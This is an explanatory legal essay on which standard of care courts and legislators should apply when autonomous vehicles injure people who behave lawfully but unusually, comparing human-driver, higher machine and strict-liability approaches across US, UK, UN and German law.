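# The standard of care for autonomous agents when people behave unusually but lawfully

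## Negligence, defects and lawful but unusual behaviour

The standard of care is the measure courts use to decide whether someone who caused harm had been careful enough. It is old and mostly settled for human drivers, but not for autonomous agents, which are machines that choose their own actions without a person directing each one. The difficulty is greatest when such a machine injures someone whose behaviour was lawful but unusual, that is, behaviour that breaks no rule but is rare enough that the system may have seldom or never encountered it. Engineers call such a situation out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the system's training and testing.

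Lawyers and legislators have proposed three main approaches. Some would hold the machine to the standard of a careful human driver. Others would hold it to the higher standard of a good automated system. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for the machine pays for the harm it caused, whether or not there was carelessness.

It helps to apply these to an invented case. A woman is pushing a loaded trolley through a city. Scaffolding has closed the pavement (sidewalk), so she walks in the road, close to the edge, which no rule forbids. A driverless taxi comes up behind her, its software classifies the trolley as a stationary object, and the taxi clips her. Her loss is $200,000.

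### What she would have to prove

Her most familiar route is a claim in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists its four elements as duty, breach, causation and damages. Duty means that the defendant owed her care, which hardly anyone disputes on a public road. Her damages are the $200,000. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the failure, and that the two are closely enough connected for a court to hold the defendant responsible, which American lawyers call proximate cause. If she had stumbled sideways half a second before the taxi drew level, too late for any driver or software to react, the wrong label on the trolley would not have caused her injury.

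The standard of care belongs to the breach element of negligence, and the test for breach is objective. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Trying hard is no defence, and neither is inexperience; English judges hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. At first sight this test suits a machine, since nobody has to establish what the software "intended". It also makes a system's lack of previous encounters with trolleys seem a weak excuse, much as never having driven at night would be for a human.

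The reasonable-person standard is based on people, but software fails differently. Gregory Keating, a tort scholar at the University of Southern California, describes the difference as one between a lapse and a lack of competence, as Puro reported in *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?* (2026). A driver who misses someone walking a bicycle across the road was usually able to see her but made a mistake. Software that cannot recognise her will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. Much of the disagreement among proponents of the three yardsticks is about whether this difference should change the test, and in which direction.

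The woman could also sue over a defect in the taxi rather than over how it drove. Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds, and Greenberg Traurig gives a driverless example of each: a faulty sensor is a manufacturing defect, an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians do is a design defect, and poor disclosure of the conditions a system can handle is a failure to warn. The trolley case looks like a design defect, because the taxi worked as designed and every other taxi in the fleet would presumably have done the same. To win, she would usually have to show that there was a safer reasonable alternative design or that the taxi fell short of what ordinary consumers expect. Plaintiffs' lawyers are beginning to make the consumer argument about autonomous vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous vehicles driverless does not mean liability less*.

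In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the taxi should have slowed down or moved over. In a design case, it judges choices that engineers made months or years earlier. Her experts might argue that a rule such as "slow beside any unidentified object next to a closed pavement" was available and cheap. The company's experts would answer that such a rule would make taxis brake for every skip and traffic cone in the city, causing rear-end collisions. Keating suspects that courts will default to treating the car as a human driver and then add a product liability analysis, and he calls design litigation over fast-changing AI "very complicated". With $200,000 at stake, the experts' fees could use up a good part of whatever she won.

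Strict liability would remove the argument about care. She would have to prove that the taxi hit her and the losses she suffered. Americans often describe product liability as strict already, but in many states it is strict mostly in name. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) points out that in those states a manufacturer generally escapes liability if it used reasonable care and its product met the state of the art. The taxi's maker could then reply, perhaps truthfully, that no system on the market that year would have recognised the trolley. That reply might win the case in those states, but it would be irrelevant under a rule that really was strict.

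### Who answers when nobody drives

A standard of care applies to a particular defendant, and who that is depends on what kind of system was running. Supervised driver assistance steers and brakes while a human must keep watching. A Connecticut General Assembly (2026) research report describes this as Level 2 on the usual scale of driving automation and gives Cadillac's Super Cruise as an example; Tesla's Autopilot is another. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a supervising human, as in a robotaxi. It is Level 4 if it works only within set areas or conditions. At Level 3, the car drives but a human must be ready to take over. If the car asks the human to take over too late, or the human ignores the request, both the maker and the driver may face a claim. Greenberg Traurig reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because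 of this risk.

When a supervised system crashes, the person in the seat is the obvious defendant, though not always the only one. In February 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour on a Californian motorway. The engine was parked across the lanes while its crew dealt with an earlier crash. The Tesla's driver died and his brother was badly hurt. The brother's lawyers argued that the car was defective and that the name "Autopilot" had misled buyers about what the system could do. Tesla settled before a jury heard the case (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

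Prosecutors have also focused first on the human. When a prototype Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In Keating's reading, Uber faced minimal legal exposure.

Take the human out and the list of possible defendants grows. It includes the carmaker, the developer of the driving system, the company that operates the fleet, any remote operator, and the owner. Keating compares the problem to the old law of straying cattle, in which the owner pays for the grass the cow eats, and then asks who the owner of the cow is meant to be here. State legislators have given different answers:

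- In Tennessee the automated system counts as the legal driver when a court decides what the vehicle's owner owes, according to Mondaq's *Who's liable when AI takes the wheel*. Michigan, Florida and Nevada have limited a manufacturer's liability where somebody else modified the car after its sale.
- Iowa lawmakers advanced a bill in February 2026 that would make the owner liable for a crash. Labour unions and trial lawyers backed it and the car industry opposed it, as Hanson reported in *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* (2026).
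- Missouri's lower chamber also chose the owner, in the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208*.

When one robotaxi company develops, runs and owns its cars, the choice among defendants matters little. It would matter a great deal if the taxi in the invented case belonged to a small local firm that had bought the car and had no control over its software. A rule that makes the owner pay would give the injured woman a defendant who is easy to find, but that owner could not have prevented the collision and would need a second lawsuit to try to recover the money from the developer.

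### Lawful, reasonable, foreseeable

Lawfulness, reasonableness and foreseeability are separate matters, and the taxi company would be confusing them if it replied that people do not belong in the carriageway. Conduct is lawful if it breaks no rule, reasonable if the person took proper care for herself and others, and foreseeable if a reasonable actor would have anticipated this kind of event, however rare. For example, stepping off a New York kerb mid-block while looking at a phone is lawful, careless and completely foreseeable.

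How common a kind of behaviour is tells us little about whether it is legal, as a few road examples show.

| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A pedestrian crosses at a marked crossing on the walk signal | A driver does 35 in a 30 zone |
| **Unusual** | A woman pushes a trolley along the carriageway past scaffolding; a fire engine stands across motorway lanes | A driver reverses along a motorway to reach a missed exit |

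A car designed on the assumption that everyone obeys the rules would cope badly with speeding, which happens every day. If engineers planned only for common events, they would leave out the trolley and the fire engine, whose users have done nothing wrong. Both drivers in the right-hand column have broken a rule, but only a very careless designer would fail to expect the one doing 35. Legal doctrine and case law address how rare an event must be before a designer may leave it out.

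Obeying traffic law does not prove that a driver took reasonable care. Someone who drives at the speed limit in thick fog may well be negligent. Missouri's bill similarly requires a driverless car to be capable of following traffic law "when reasonable to do so". A careful driver might break the law by crossing a solid line to give the woman with the trolley more room, while a car that obeyed the law by staying in its lane might hit her.

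An injured person who broke a rule does not always lose her claim. California requires a pedestrian outside a crosswalk to yield to any vehicle near enough to be an immediate hazard, but the same provision, which FindLaw reproduces as current to January 2026, preserves the driver's duty to take due care for her. A court will hold the breach against her, but in most American states it will reduce her award by her share of the fault instead of refusing it.

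The line between lawful and unlawful behaviour also changes. California's Vehicle Code section 21955 (Public.Law) still forbids pedestrians to cross between neighbouring signal-controlled junctions except in a crosswalk, although people often say that the Freedom to Walk Act legalised jaywalking. Since the act took effect in January 2023, police may not stop pedestrians for crossing this way unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. *The reasonably careful jaywalker* (Daily Journal) accordingly describes the act as stopping short of full decriminalisation. Legislators did not define "reasonably careful person", but a Sacramento police bulletin tells officers to treat it as the objective test from civil negligence (Ratcliffe, *Assembly Bill 2147 "Jaywalking"*, 2023), so officers now make roughly the judgement that a jury would make later.

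The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 98* (2024) went further, allowing pedestrians to cross any roadway except a limited-access highway at any point, and to cross against the signal. Pedestrians who do so have no right of way and must yield to traffic that has it, but failing to yield is no longer a violation. Everyone still has a duty of due care. A spokesperson for the mayor said that people might still be liable in civil actions for accidents their jaywalking caused (KSL, *Crossing against the light?*).

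Crossing mid-block can therefore be legal in Manhattan and illegal, though seldom punishable, in Los Angeles. A negligence case would look much the same in both cities, since both sides owe due care in each. New Yorkers crossed mid-block in great numbers long before the council voted, so although the vote changed the law, it probably did not change what a competent designer of driverless cars should have expected.

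### The unsettled standard

No American appeals court has yet settled which standard applies to a driverless car. The most prominent verdict, which a Miami jury returned against Tesla in 2025, concerned a driver-supervised system. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it or at least cut the damages (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). Few such cases reach an appeals court. Tesla has usually settled fatal-crash suits shortly before trial, according to IT之家, and a confidential settlement leaves no ruling for later courts to follow.

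The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that dozens of states have authorised automated vehicles while relying on their existing liability rules. It argues that judges can adapt the common law, and that legislators should step in only if litigation exposes gaps. That approach is sensible if cases reach judgment, but if most end in private settlements, the gaps may stay hidden for a long time. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would not fill them either, because it would create no new liability rules, according to Greenberg Traurig.

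The same firm wrote that legislatures had adopted neither strict liability nor a "reasonable computer driver" test. Utah's lawmakers are at least a partial exception. They approved *S.B. 292*, under which an injured person can claim up to $100,000 by proving that the automated system was a proximate cause of the harm. A separate negligence claim is capped at $1 million, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah lawmakers approve legal framework for driverless cars hoping to attract companies*. Under the bill, the woman with the trolley could recover half of her $200,000 loss without proving negligence. To recover all of it, she would have to prove negligence, and for that she would need to know whose conduct the taxi's should match.

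A Missouri House bill would judge an automated system by whether it drove as "a careful and prudent driver" would in the same or similar circumstances, without making the software a legal person. The House passed it in March 2026 and a Senate committee voted in its favour on 20 April, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Neither that tracker nor LegiPlex's *Missouri House Bill HB2069* (2026) shows the bill becoming law.

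## The case for judging machines as careful human drivers

Missouri's "careful and prudent driver" test applies ordinary negligence law to the machine as if it were a human driver. The most developed version of this idea comes from William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years.

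### The computer driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, urge legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver" so that an injured person can sue the manufacturer for negligence over how its system drove. The category is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a limited purpose, much as it treats a company as a person who can own land. Software cannot owe anyone a duty or pay damages, but the fiction would let a court find that the software drove negligently and hold the manufacturer liable.

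*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) turned the proposal into draft statutory language. A computer driver would be negligent whenever a court or jury found that it took less care than expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Jurors would compare what the car did with what such a human would have done in the same situation, so nobody would have to read the code, find the missing training example or show that engineers could have built the system differently. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the bad driving caused her loss, and the manufacturer could still argue that she was partly to blame.

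Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, illustrate the proposal with a car whose maker has told customers that they may nap while it drives. An hour into a trip, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and the police arrest the sleeping occupant. If a human had been driving, the civil case would be short, because American courts usually treat an unexcused breach of a traffic law as negligence in itself. Koopman and Widen want the case to be just as short when a computer is driving, with the manufacturer as the defendant.

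A victim whose behaviour was lawful but odd has a harder case than that pedestrian, since the car may have broken no rule either. The jury can then only compare the car with an imagined human driver, and the outcome depends heavily on how much that driver anticipates. Koopman and Widen expect the driver to anticipate a good deal. Drawing on a real robotaxi crash, they describe an automated car turning across the path of an oncoming vehicle at night. The software assumed the other vehicle would slow down and turn off, because a lane marking required it to. The vehicle went straight on, and the automated car stopped in front of it. The other driver was speeding and ignored the marking, yet they think the automated car should have waited, since nothing in the other vehicle's movement suggested a turn.

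British guidance for human drivers also supports this standard. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on translating road rules into computer logic, interprets the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain. On its interpretation, drivers owe pedestrians a greater duty of care than pedestrians owe them, and they should drive defensively, anticipating what others may do. A driver who follows this guidance slows down for someone behaving inexplicably at the roadside.

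### Why not simply sue over the product?

An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry said in 2017 that product liability should govern harm caused by computer drivers. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability available but think ordinary fault-based law is cheaper and more efficient for what they call "garden-variety" accidents. Their concern is with expenses like those of a design claim over the trolley collision. MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty* (2025), an article on partly self-driving cars, also describes product liability as unpromising for injured people because of how most American jurisdictions handle such claims.

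The number of accidents matters too, because if computers take over much of the driving, they will also take over many of its everyday accidents, such as those that leave dented doors and broken wrists. Koopman (2023) argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that product liability should keep its usual role but should not be the only recourse for everyday mishaps. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a congressional subcommittee that product liability should be a last resort.

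Equal treatment is another reason to hold machines to the standard of a careful human driver. Someone hit by a robotaxi has done nothing to deserve a weaker claim than someone hit by a human driver in the same circumstances. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, worry that manufacturers could use the complexity of shared control to avoid liability, so that injured people lose money they would have recovered from a careless human. Their remedy includes fixed rules on who is liable while control passes between computer and human.

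The last reason is specific to the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, licensing and driving. Software that drives is arguably both equipment and driver. Widen and Koopman warn that if lawmakers treat it only as equipment, responsibility for bad driving will shift from the states to the federal government. The legal fiction of a computer driver keeps that responsibility with the states. Koopman therefore asked Congress for a federal duty of care for computer drivers equal to a human's under the same conditions. State courts would then apply their own tort and product law.

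These are good reasons, and the argument about cost is probably the strongest, though it is weaker in rare cases. It is less obvious how a careful driver would respond to a man walking a llama along a dual carriageway than to a red light, and both sides might hire experts on human reactions to argue about it. The manufacturer will also usually hold the sensor recordings. Even so, a dispute over a few seconds of driving ought to cost much less than one over years of engineering.

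### The careful and competent driver in British law

Great Britain has written a human benchmark into statute, though for a different purpose. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer than they would be without such vehicles. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. In a consultation on safety ambitions, the UK government (2022) reasoned that the law already expects people to drive this way, and that drivers who meet this standard are safer than the average driver.

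The choice was contested from the start. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft principles, recounts that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had put forward three options. A self-driving vehicle could be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or
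- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on a standard. The Commissions therefore left the choice to the Secretary of State for Transport in their joint report of January 2022. When the government then proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

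The first option gives more protection than the third to someone behaving unusually. A fleet could do much better than the average driver on total collisions while handling people with trolleys badly, because there are too few of them to affect the total much. A standard that describes careful driving applies to each encounter, however rare.

The consultation opened on 17 June 2026. Under the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should:

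1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
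8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits for which their makers designed them;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Principles 3, 7 and 9 bear most directly on a person who acts oddly. Principle 3 covers potential hazards as well as existing ones, and the action must be timely and fit the context. A closed pavement would therefore be a warning even before anyone appeared in the road. The explanation of principle 7 mentions consideration around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people, without requiring that they behave normally. Principle 9 comes closest to the out-of-distribution problem. A vehicle should recognise its limits, including those of its driving software, and have a strategy ready for when it may exceed them. Software that cannot identify a trolley could meet that principle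 by slowing down, but not by confidently classifying the trolley as a bollard and driving on.

The draft is less detailed about how rare an event a designer has to plan for. It also lacks an exception like Missouri's "when reasonable to do so". Principle 1 covers road markings without qualification, and the draft does not specify when a vehicle may cross a solid line to make room for someone.

The government wrote the principles in terms of behaviour and declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It reasoned that early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results and that collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise, whereas examiners can test behaviour beforehand. A jury faces the same limitation when judging a single crash, which is one reason the careful-driver standard carries over so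 easily from regulators to courts. The government also rejected a standard higher than the careful human driver, in part because nobody had defined one that could be measured.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, backed the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December. According to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, the final statement should go before Parliament for approval in 2027.

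### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. There are two sets, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties with different ways of certifying cars. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both apply from Level 3 upwards, so they don't cover supervised driver assistance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

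The clause, as reproduced in the British consultation paper, requires the system to deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", with the opening qualifier "as a general concept". Press accounts mostly shortened this to a "competent" driver. Manufacturers show that they have met the standard mainly through a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), an audited safety management system, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. Fixed tests with a pass mark play a smaller part.

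How manufacturers should apply the general concept in engineering was still under discussion after the vote. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver, a model of a human whose responses engineers can compare with the system's in the same scenario, or work from a description of careful behaviour, as the British draft does. The proposal does not presume that either approach is better, and a company may combine them, so two manufacturers could satisfy the same clause with different ideas of a careful driver.

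Engineers also have to decide which behaviour to test against. An annex to the regulation lists things that pedestrians, cyclists and animals may do. In May 2026 a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some experts asked whether the systems would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting. Any list of behaviours is finite, and lawful but unusual conduct is by definition what it is most likely to omit.

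UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while the British government, writing a week before the vote, expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. The Global Technical Regulation also depends on each country's own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

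### Approval and liability

The British and UN benchmarks are approval standards. Officials use them to decide whether a type of vehicle may go on the road, mostly before anything has gone wrong, and the manufacturer must supply the evidence. Widen and Koopman's test is a liability standard, although the imagined driver is nearly the same. A liability standard determines who pays after a particular crash, and under negligence law the injured person has the burden of proof.

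A vehicle can therefore pass the approval test and still drive negligently, just as a person with a clean licence can. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. In Britain, the draft principles are primarily meant to guide the Secretary of State on authorisation. The government says they could also help in assessing collisions and deciding on sanctions, but those sanctions are regulatory penalties and would not compensate the person who was hit.

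The two systems can still help each other. The UN rules require every automated vehicle to carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events for oversight. If courts can obtain those recordings, a jury will know where the car was, how fast it was going and when it began to brake, which is most of what the jury needs to compare the car with a careful human driver.

### Which human?

The meaning of "as safe as a human" depends on which human is the comparison. Koopman (2024) illustrates this in a set of slides with American figures. Alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of road deaths, speed in 26% and distraction in 9%. A 60-year-old driver is about three and a half times safer than a 16-year-old. Deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between states, and Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania alone, the most dangerous type of road is about five times as deadly per mile as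 the safest. A company can therefore make nearly any system look good through its choice of comparison group, whether that choice is careless or deliberate.

Defenders of the human standard say they never meant the average driver. Koopman specifies a "reasonable driver", whereas the average includes people who are drunk or reading their phones. Principle 10 of the British draft limits comparisons to unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The public also seems to care about the distinction. In six workshops that the British transport department commissioned, participants accepted "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

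A careful driver does more than pay attention. Waymo, the robotaxi company, compares its system with a model human called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is always alert and never tired. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with Koopman's preferred comparison, a driver who also adjusts to the context. Suppose a festival has just ended and people are wandering the street in costume. A model that begins measuring when somebody steps out will record how fast the car braked, but Koopman's driver would already have been going more slowly. His comparison is much better for lawful but unusual behaviour, because the careful response to a strange scene usually comes before there is any conflict to react to.

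Widen and Koopman's statutory wording includes "attentive and unimpaired" and otherwise relies on the level of care that people expect. A court could, and probably should, interpret that to require a careful driver, though a manufacturer would have some reason to resist this interpretation.

### Machine failures and human excuses

Software sometimes fails where hardly any human would. In 2023 testimony, Koopman described robotaxis that had driven over charged fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along a street and run into a stopped bus. He said this happened because the artificial intelligence in these vehicles is good at what it has been taught and "bad at surprises". The human standard easily covers such failures, since an attentive person who had never seen a fire hose lying across a road would still have stopped to look.

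An attentive human coming up behind the woman with the trolley would have recognised a person walking, slowed down and given her space, so the taxi drove negligently and its maker owes her the $200,000. Her lawyer would not need to explain why the software mistook the trolley for a stationary object.

The harder problem arises where a careful human would also have hit the pedestrian. Suppose a man steps backwards off the kerb to photograph a church, 25 metres in front of a car doing 30 miles per hour, with nothing beforehand to suggest he would. If an attentive human needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it covers about 20 metres before braking and needs another 13 to stop, so it hits him at roughly 24 miles per hour. An automated system that reacts in half a second stops in about 20 metres, before reaching him. Now suppose that the system, through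 some fault, also takes 1.5 seconds. It has performed far below its ability but still matched the attentive human, so on a literal reading of the test nobody is liable.

Dazzle works in a similar way. A careful driver who cannot see slows down, so low sun is never a complete excuse, but a jury may forgive the first second or two after a bend. A radar or laser scanner may have detected the road clearly throughout. These excuses exist because human bodies have limits, and it is hard to see why a machine without those limits should be allowed the same excuses. If a parked lorry hid the photographer until the last moment, however, neither a human nor a sensor on the car could have detected him, so the excuse applies to both.

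Existing law may offer part of the answer. American tort law generally expects people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it, so a racing driver cannot excuse a mistake by showing that an ordinary motorist would have made it too. British courts trying a charge of careless driving must consider what the driver actually knew, as well as what a careful driver would have known. By analogy, "similar circumstances" could include whatever the car's sensors had detected. On that reading, if the scanner had detected the photographer and the software ignored him, the manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that the sun would have blinded a human driver.

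Pressing this too far has a drawback, which explains why some people value the human limit. Marchant (2020) observes that automated vehicles can avoid so much more than human drivers that in almost any crash someone could argue that the vehicle should have detected the danger and avoided it. Manufacturers might then pay for collisions that other people caused, and their total liability could rise even as the number of accidents fell. Comparing the vehicle with a human driver limits how much manufacturers must do. Counting what the sensors detected keeps that limit roughly in place, since the jury still asks how a careful person with that information would have driven. But that person would still take a second and a half to brake, and jurors who find such a delay absurd in a machine will need a different standard.

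## The case for a higher standard than a human's

Jurors who compared the car only with a human driver would excuse the faulty system that hit the man photographing the church. Supporters of a higher standard for machines find that result hard to defend. They think the care an actor owes depends on what it can do, and courts already apply this idea to people.

### Skill, custom and the ideal driver

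Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, a person's above-average skills and knowledge are "circumstances to be taken into account" when a court decides whether they were reasonably careful. Abrahamson (2015), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Dakter v. Cavallino*, applied this to a lorry driver with 31 years' experience. Dale Cavallino's 65-foot lorry had collided on a wet road with a car turning left at a junction. A retired driving instructor testified that lorry drivers must cut their speed by a third in the wet, which Cavallino had not done. The trial judge told jurors to compare him with a reasonable lorry driver holding a commercial licence, and they assigned him 65% of the fault.

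Cavallino argued on appeal that this instruction imposed a heightened standard. The court disagreed, reasoning that everyone owes ordinary care, but a skilled person meets that standard only by using the skill. A treatise that Abrahamson quotes applies the same reasoning to milk hauliers, hockey coaches and expert skiers. If that is right, machines need no new standard, because a car that can brake within half a second must use that ability to meet the existing one.

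This argument has a gap because the rule covers only skills that the defendant actually has. The maker of the faulty system could reply that its car was unable to brake so quickly that day. A companion rule in Abrahamson's opinion closes most of the gap by requiring anyone who practises a trade to act as a reasonable member of that trade would. For a driving system, the trade could be professional driving or automated driving, and people have defended both choices.

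Comparing defendants with their trade works badly if the whole trade is careless. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, lost two coal barges off New Jersey in an easterly gale. Working radios would have brought them a weather warning in time, but only one line of coastal tugs supplied radios. The other owners relied on whatever sets their crews owned. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The longer extract in Whitney includes his practical reason, that an adequate set cost little and worked fairly reliably. American courts still cite the decision. Go Syfert's case-law page, *The Tj Hooper*, lists an Ohio court that quoted it in 1999 in litigation over a train derailment.

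Under Hand's reasoning, a robotaxi company could not defend its cars' failure to recognise people pushing trolleys merely by showing that competitors' cars failed too. The tug case would not help the plaintiff, however, if no fix had been available at the time.

A robotaxi company may be a common carrier, a business that transports anyone who pays. Many American states require carriers to take more than ordinary care of their passengers, and California's Civil Code requires "utmost care and diligence". The usual justification is that passengers give up control over their own safety. New York's highest court abandoned the rule in 1998, in a case about a collapsed bus seat, because it considered ordinary care flexible enough to account for that loss of control. Where the rule survives, it protects only passengers. If a robotaxi swerved and injured both a passenger and a pedestrian, the company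 would have owed the pedestrian only ordinary care, even though the pedestrian never chose to deal with it.

German law comes closest to asking what a perfect driver would have done. When motor vehicles collide, their keepers (roughly, their owners) can be liable whether or not anyone was careless. Under section 17(3) of the Road Traffic Act, a keeper escapes liability if the accident was unavoidable, which requires that both keeper and driver took every care the circumstances called for. Courts compare the driver with an "ideal driver", who is much more attentive and skilful than average. They ask how the ideal driver would have reacted to the danger and whether he would have got into it in the first place. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice decided that someone who exceeds the recommended 130 kilometres per hour on an unrestricted motorway normally cannot rely on this defence, even though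 the speed is lawful.

The ideal driver has the anticipation that lawful but unusual behaviour requires. The ideal-driver test is a less useful precedent for negligence law, because a keeper who fails it loses a defence to liability without fault and is not found careless. The section 17(3) defence also does not work against a pedestrian's claim, where the keeper must show force majeure instead. Nor can a keeper use it if the accident was caused by a failure of the vehicle's equipment, presumably including its driving software.

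### Abbott's reasonable computer

The fullest case for a machine benchmark is *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) by Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey. Abbott begins by asking for more lenient treatment of machines, arguing that existing law penalises automation. A business whose employee injures someone pays only if the employee was careless, whereas the supplier of a machine that does the same harm is strictly liable for defects. If a human and a computer cost the same, this difference gives businesses a reason to choose the human, even where the computer is safer.

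He would make a supplier liable only in negligence if it can prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its system is safer on average than a person. The test would be much like Widen and Koopman's. At this stage, the court would still judge the computer's conduct against a reasonable person's, and the manufacturer and others in the supply chain would pay any damages.

Abbott limits the change to computers that take a person's place, and he illustrates the limit with three crane accidents. In one, a human operator mistakes the drop-off point and lands a steel frame on a passer-by. In another, a crane tips over in normal use. In the third, an unmanned crane run by a computer makes the same mistake as the human operator. Current law treats the unmanned crane like the one that tipped over, as a defective product. Abbott would treat it like the human operator, because the computer was doing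 a worker's job and made the same mistake a worker did.

Abbott admits that moving to negligence weakens the manufacturer's incentive to improve its product, but argues that once machines are much safer than people, putting more of them on the road saves more lives than improving the existing ones. Suppose a human driver kills one person per 100 million miles and a computer kills one per billion, and each drives ten billion miles. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind would reduce it to 20.

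That calculation doesn't account for who dies. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that have fewer collisions overall than human drivers but hit white cars more often, and he would still apply negligence when one hits a white car. People with trolleys could likewise be hit more often, but they would still have a claim, because the court would compare the car's conduct with a reasonable person's, and Abbott expects a system to be liable in any area where it does worse than people. Strict liability also returns if the leniency proves undeserved, for example if a maker predicts one death per 200 million miles and plaintiffs show one per 50 million.

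Widen and Koopman want their test because they expect it to help injured people, who can seldom afford a claim about design, whereas Abbott expects it to reduce what manufacturers pay. Both could be right if most of the saving came from lower fees for lawyers and experts. Otherwise, one side has misjudged how strict product liability is in practice, and the state-of-the-art defence suggests that Abbott overestimates its strictness.

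His more radical proposal is that once computers are safer than human drivers and practical to use, courts should judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car doing 40 miles per hour. Abbott assumes that an automated car would stop in about 100 feet. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the photographer, an attentive human needs about 163 feet to stop and reaches the child at roughly 17 miles per hour. That driver would probably escape liability today but would be liable under Abbott's rule.

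This is less of a break with precedent than it seems. English judges refused in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) to make allowances for a defendant of below-average intelligence, and a Minnesota court in 1919 held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a boy. Both were held to a standard that their best efforts did not meet, and Abbott's rule would do the same to good human drivers. He makes exceptions where no automated system existed or was available to the driver, where one was prohibitively expensive (he imagines a perfectly safe car costing $1 million), or where there was an overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation requiring a human.

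A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2018) warned that holding people to the machines' standard could quickly push human activity out of daily life. Abbott accepts that insurance would become too expensive for many human drivers, but answers that those who value the freedom to drive could continue if they paid for their accidents. That answer suits a wealthy enthusiast better than a nurse who works night shifts, unless courts read the exceptions for cost and availability generously.

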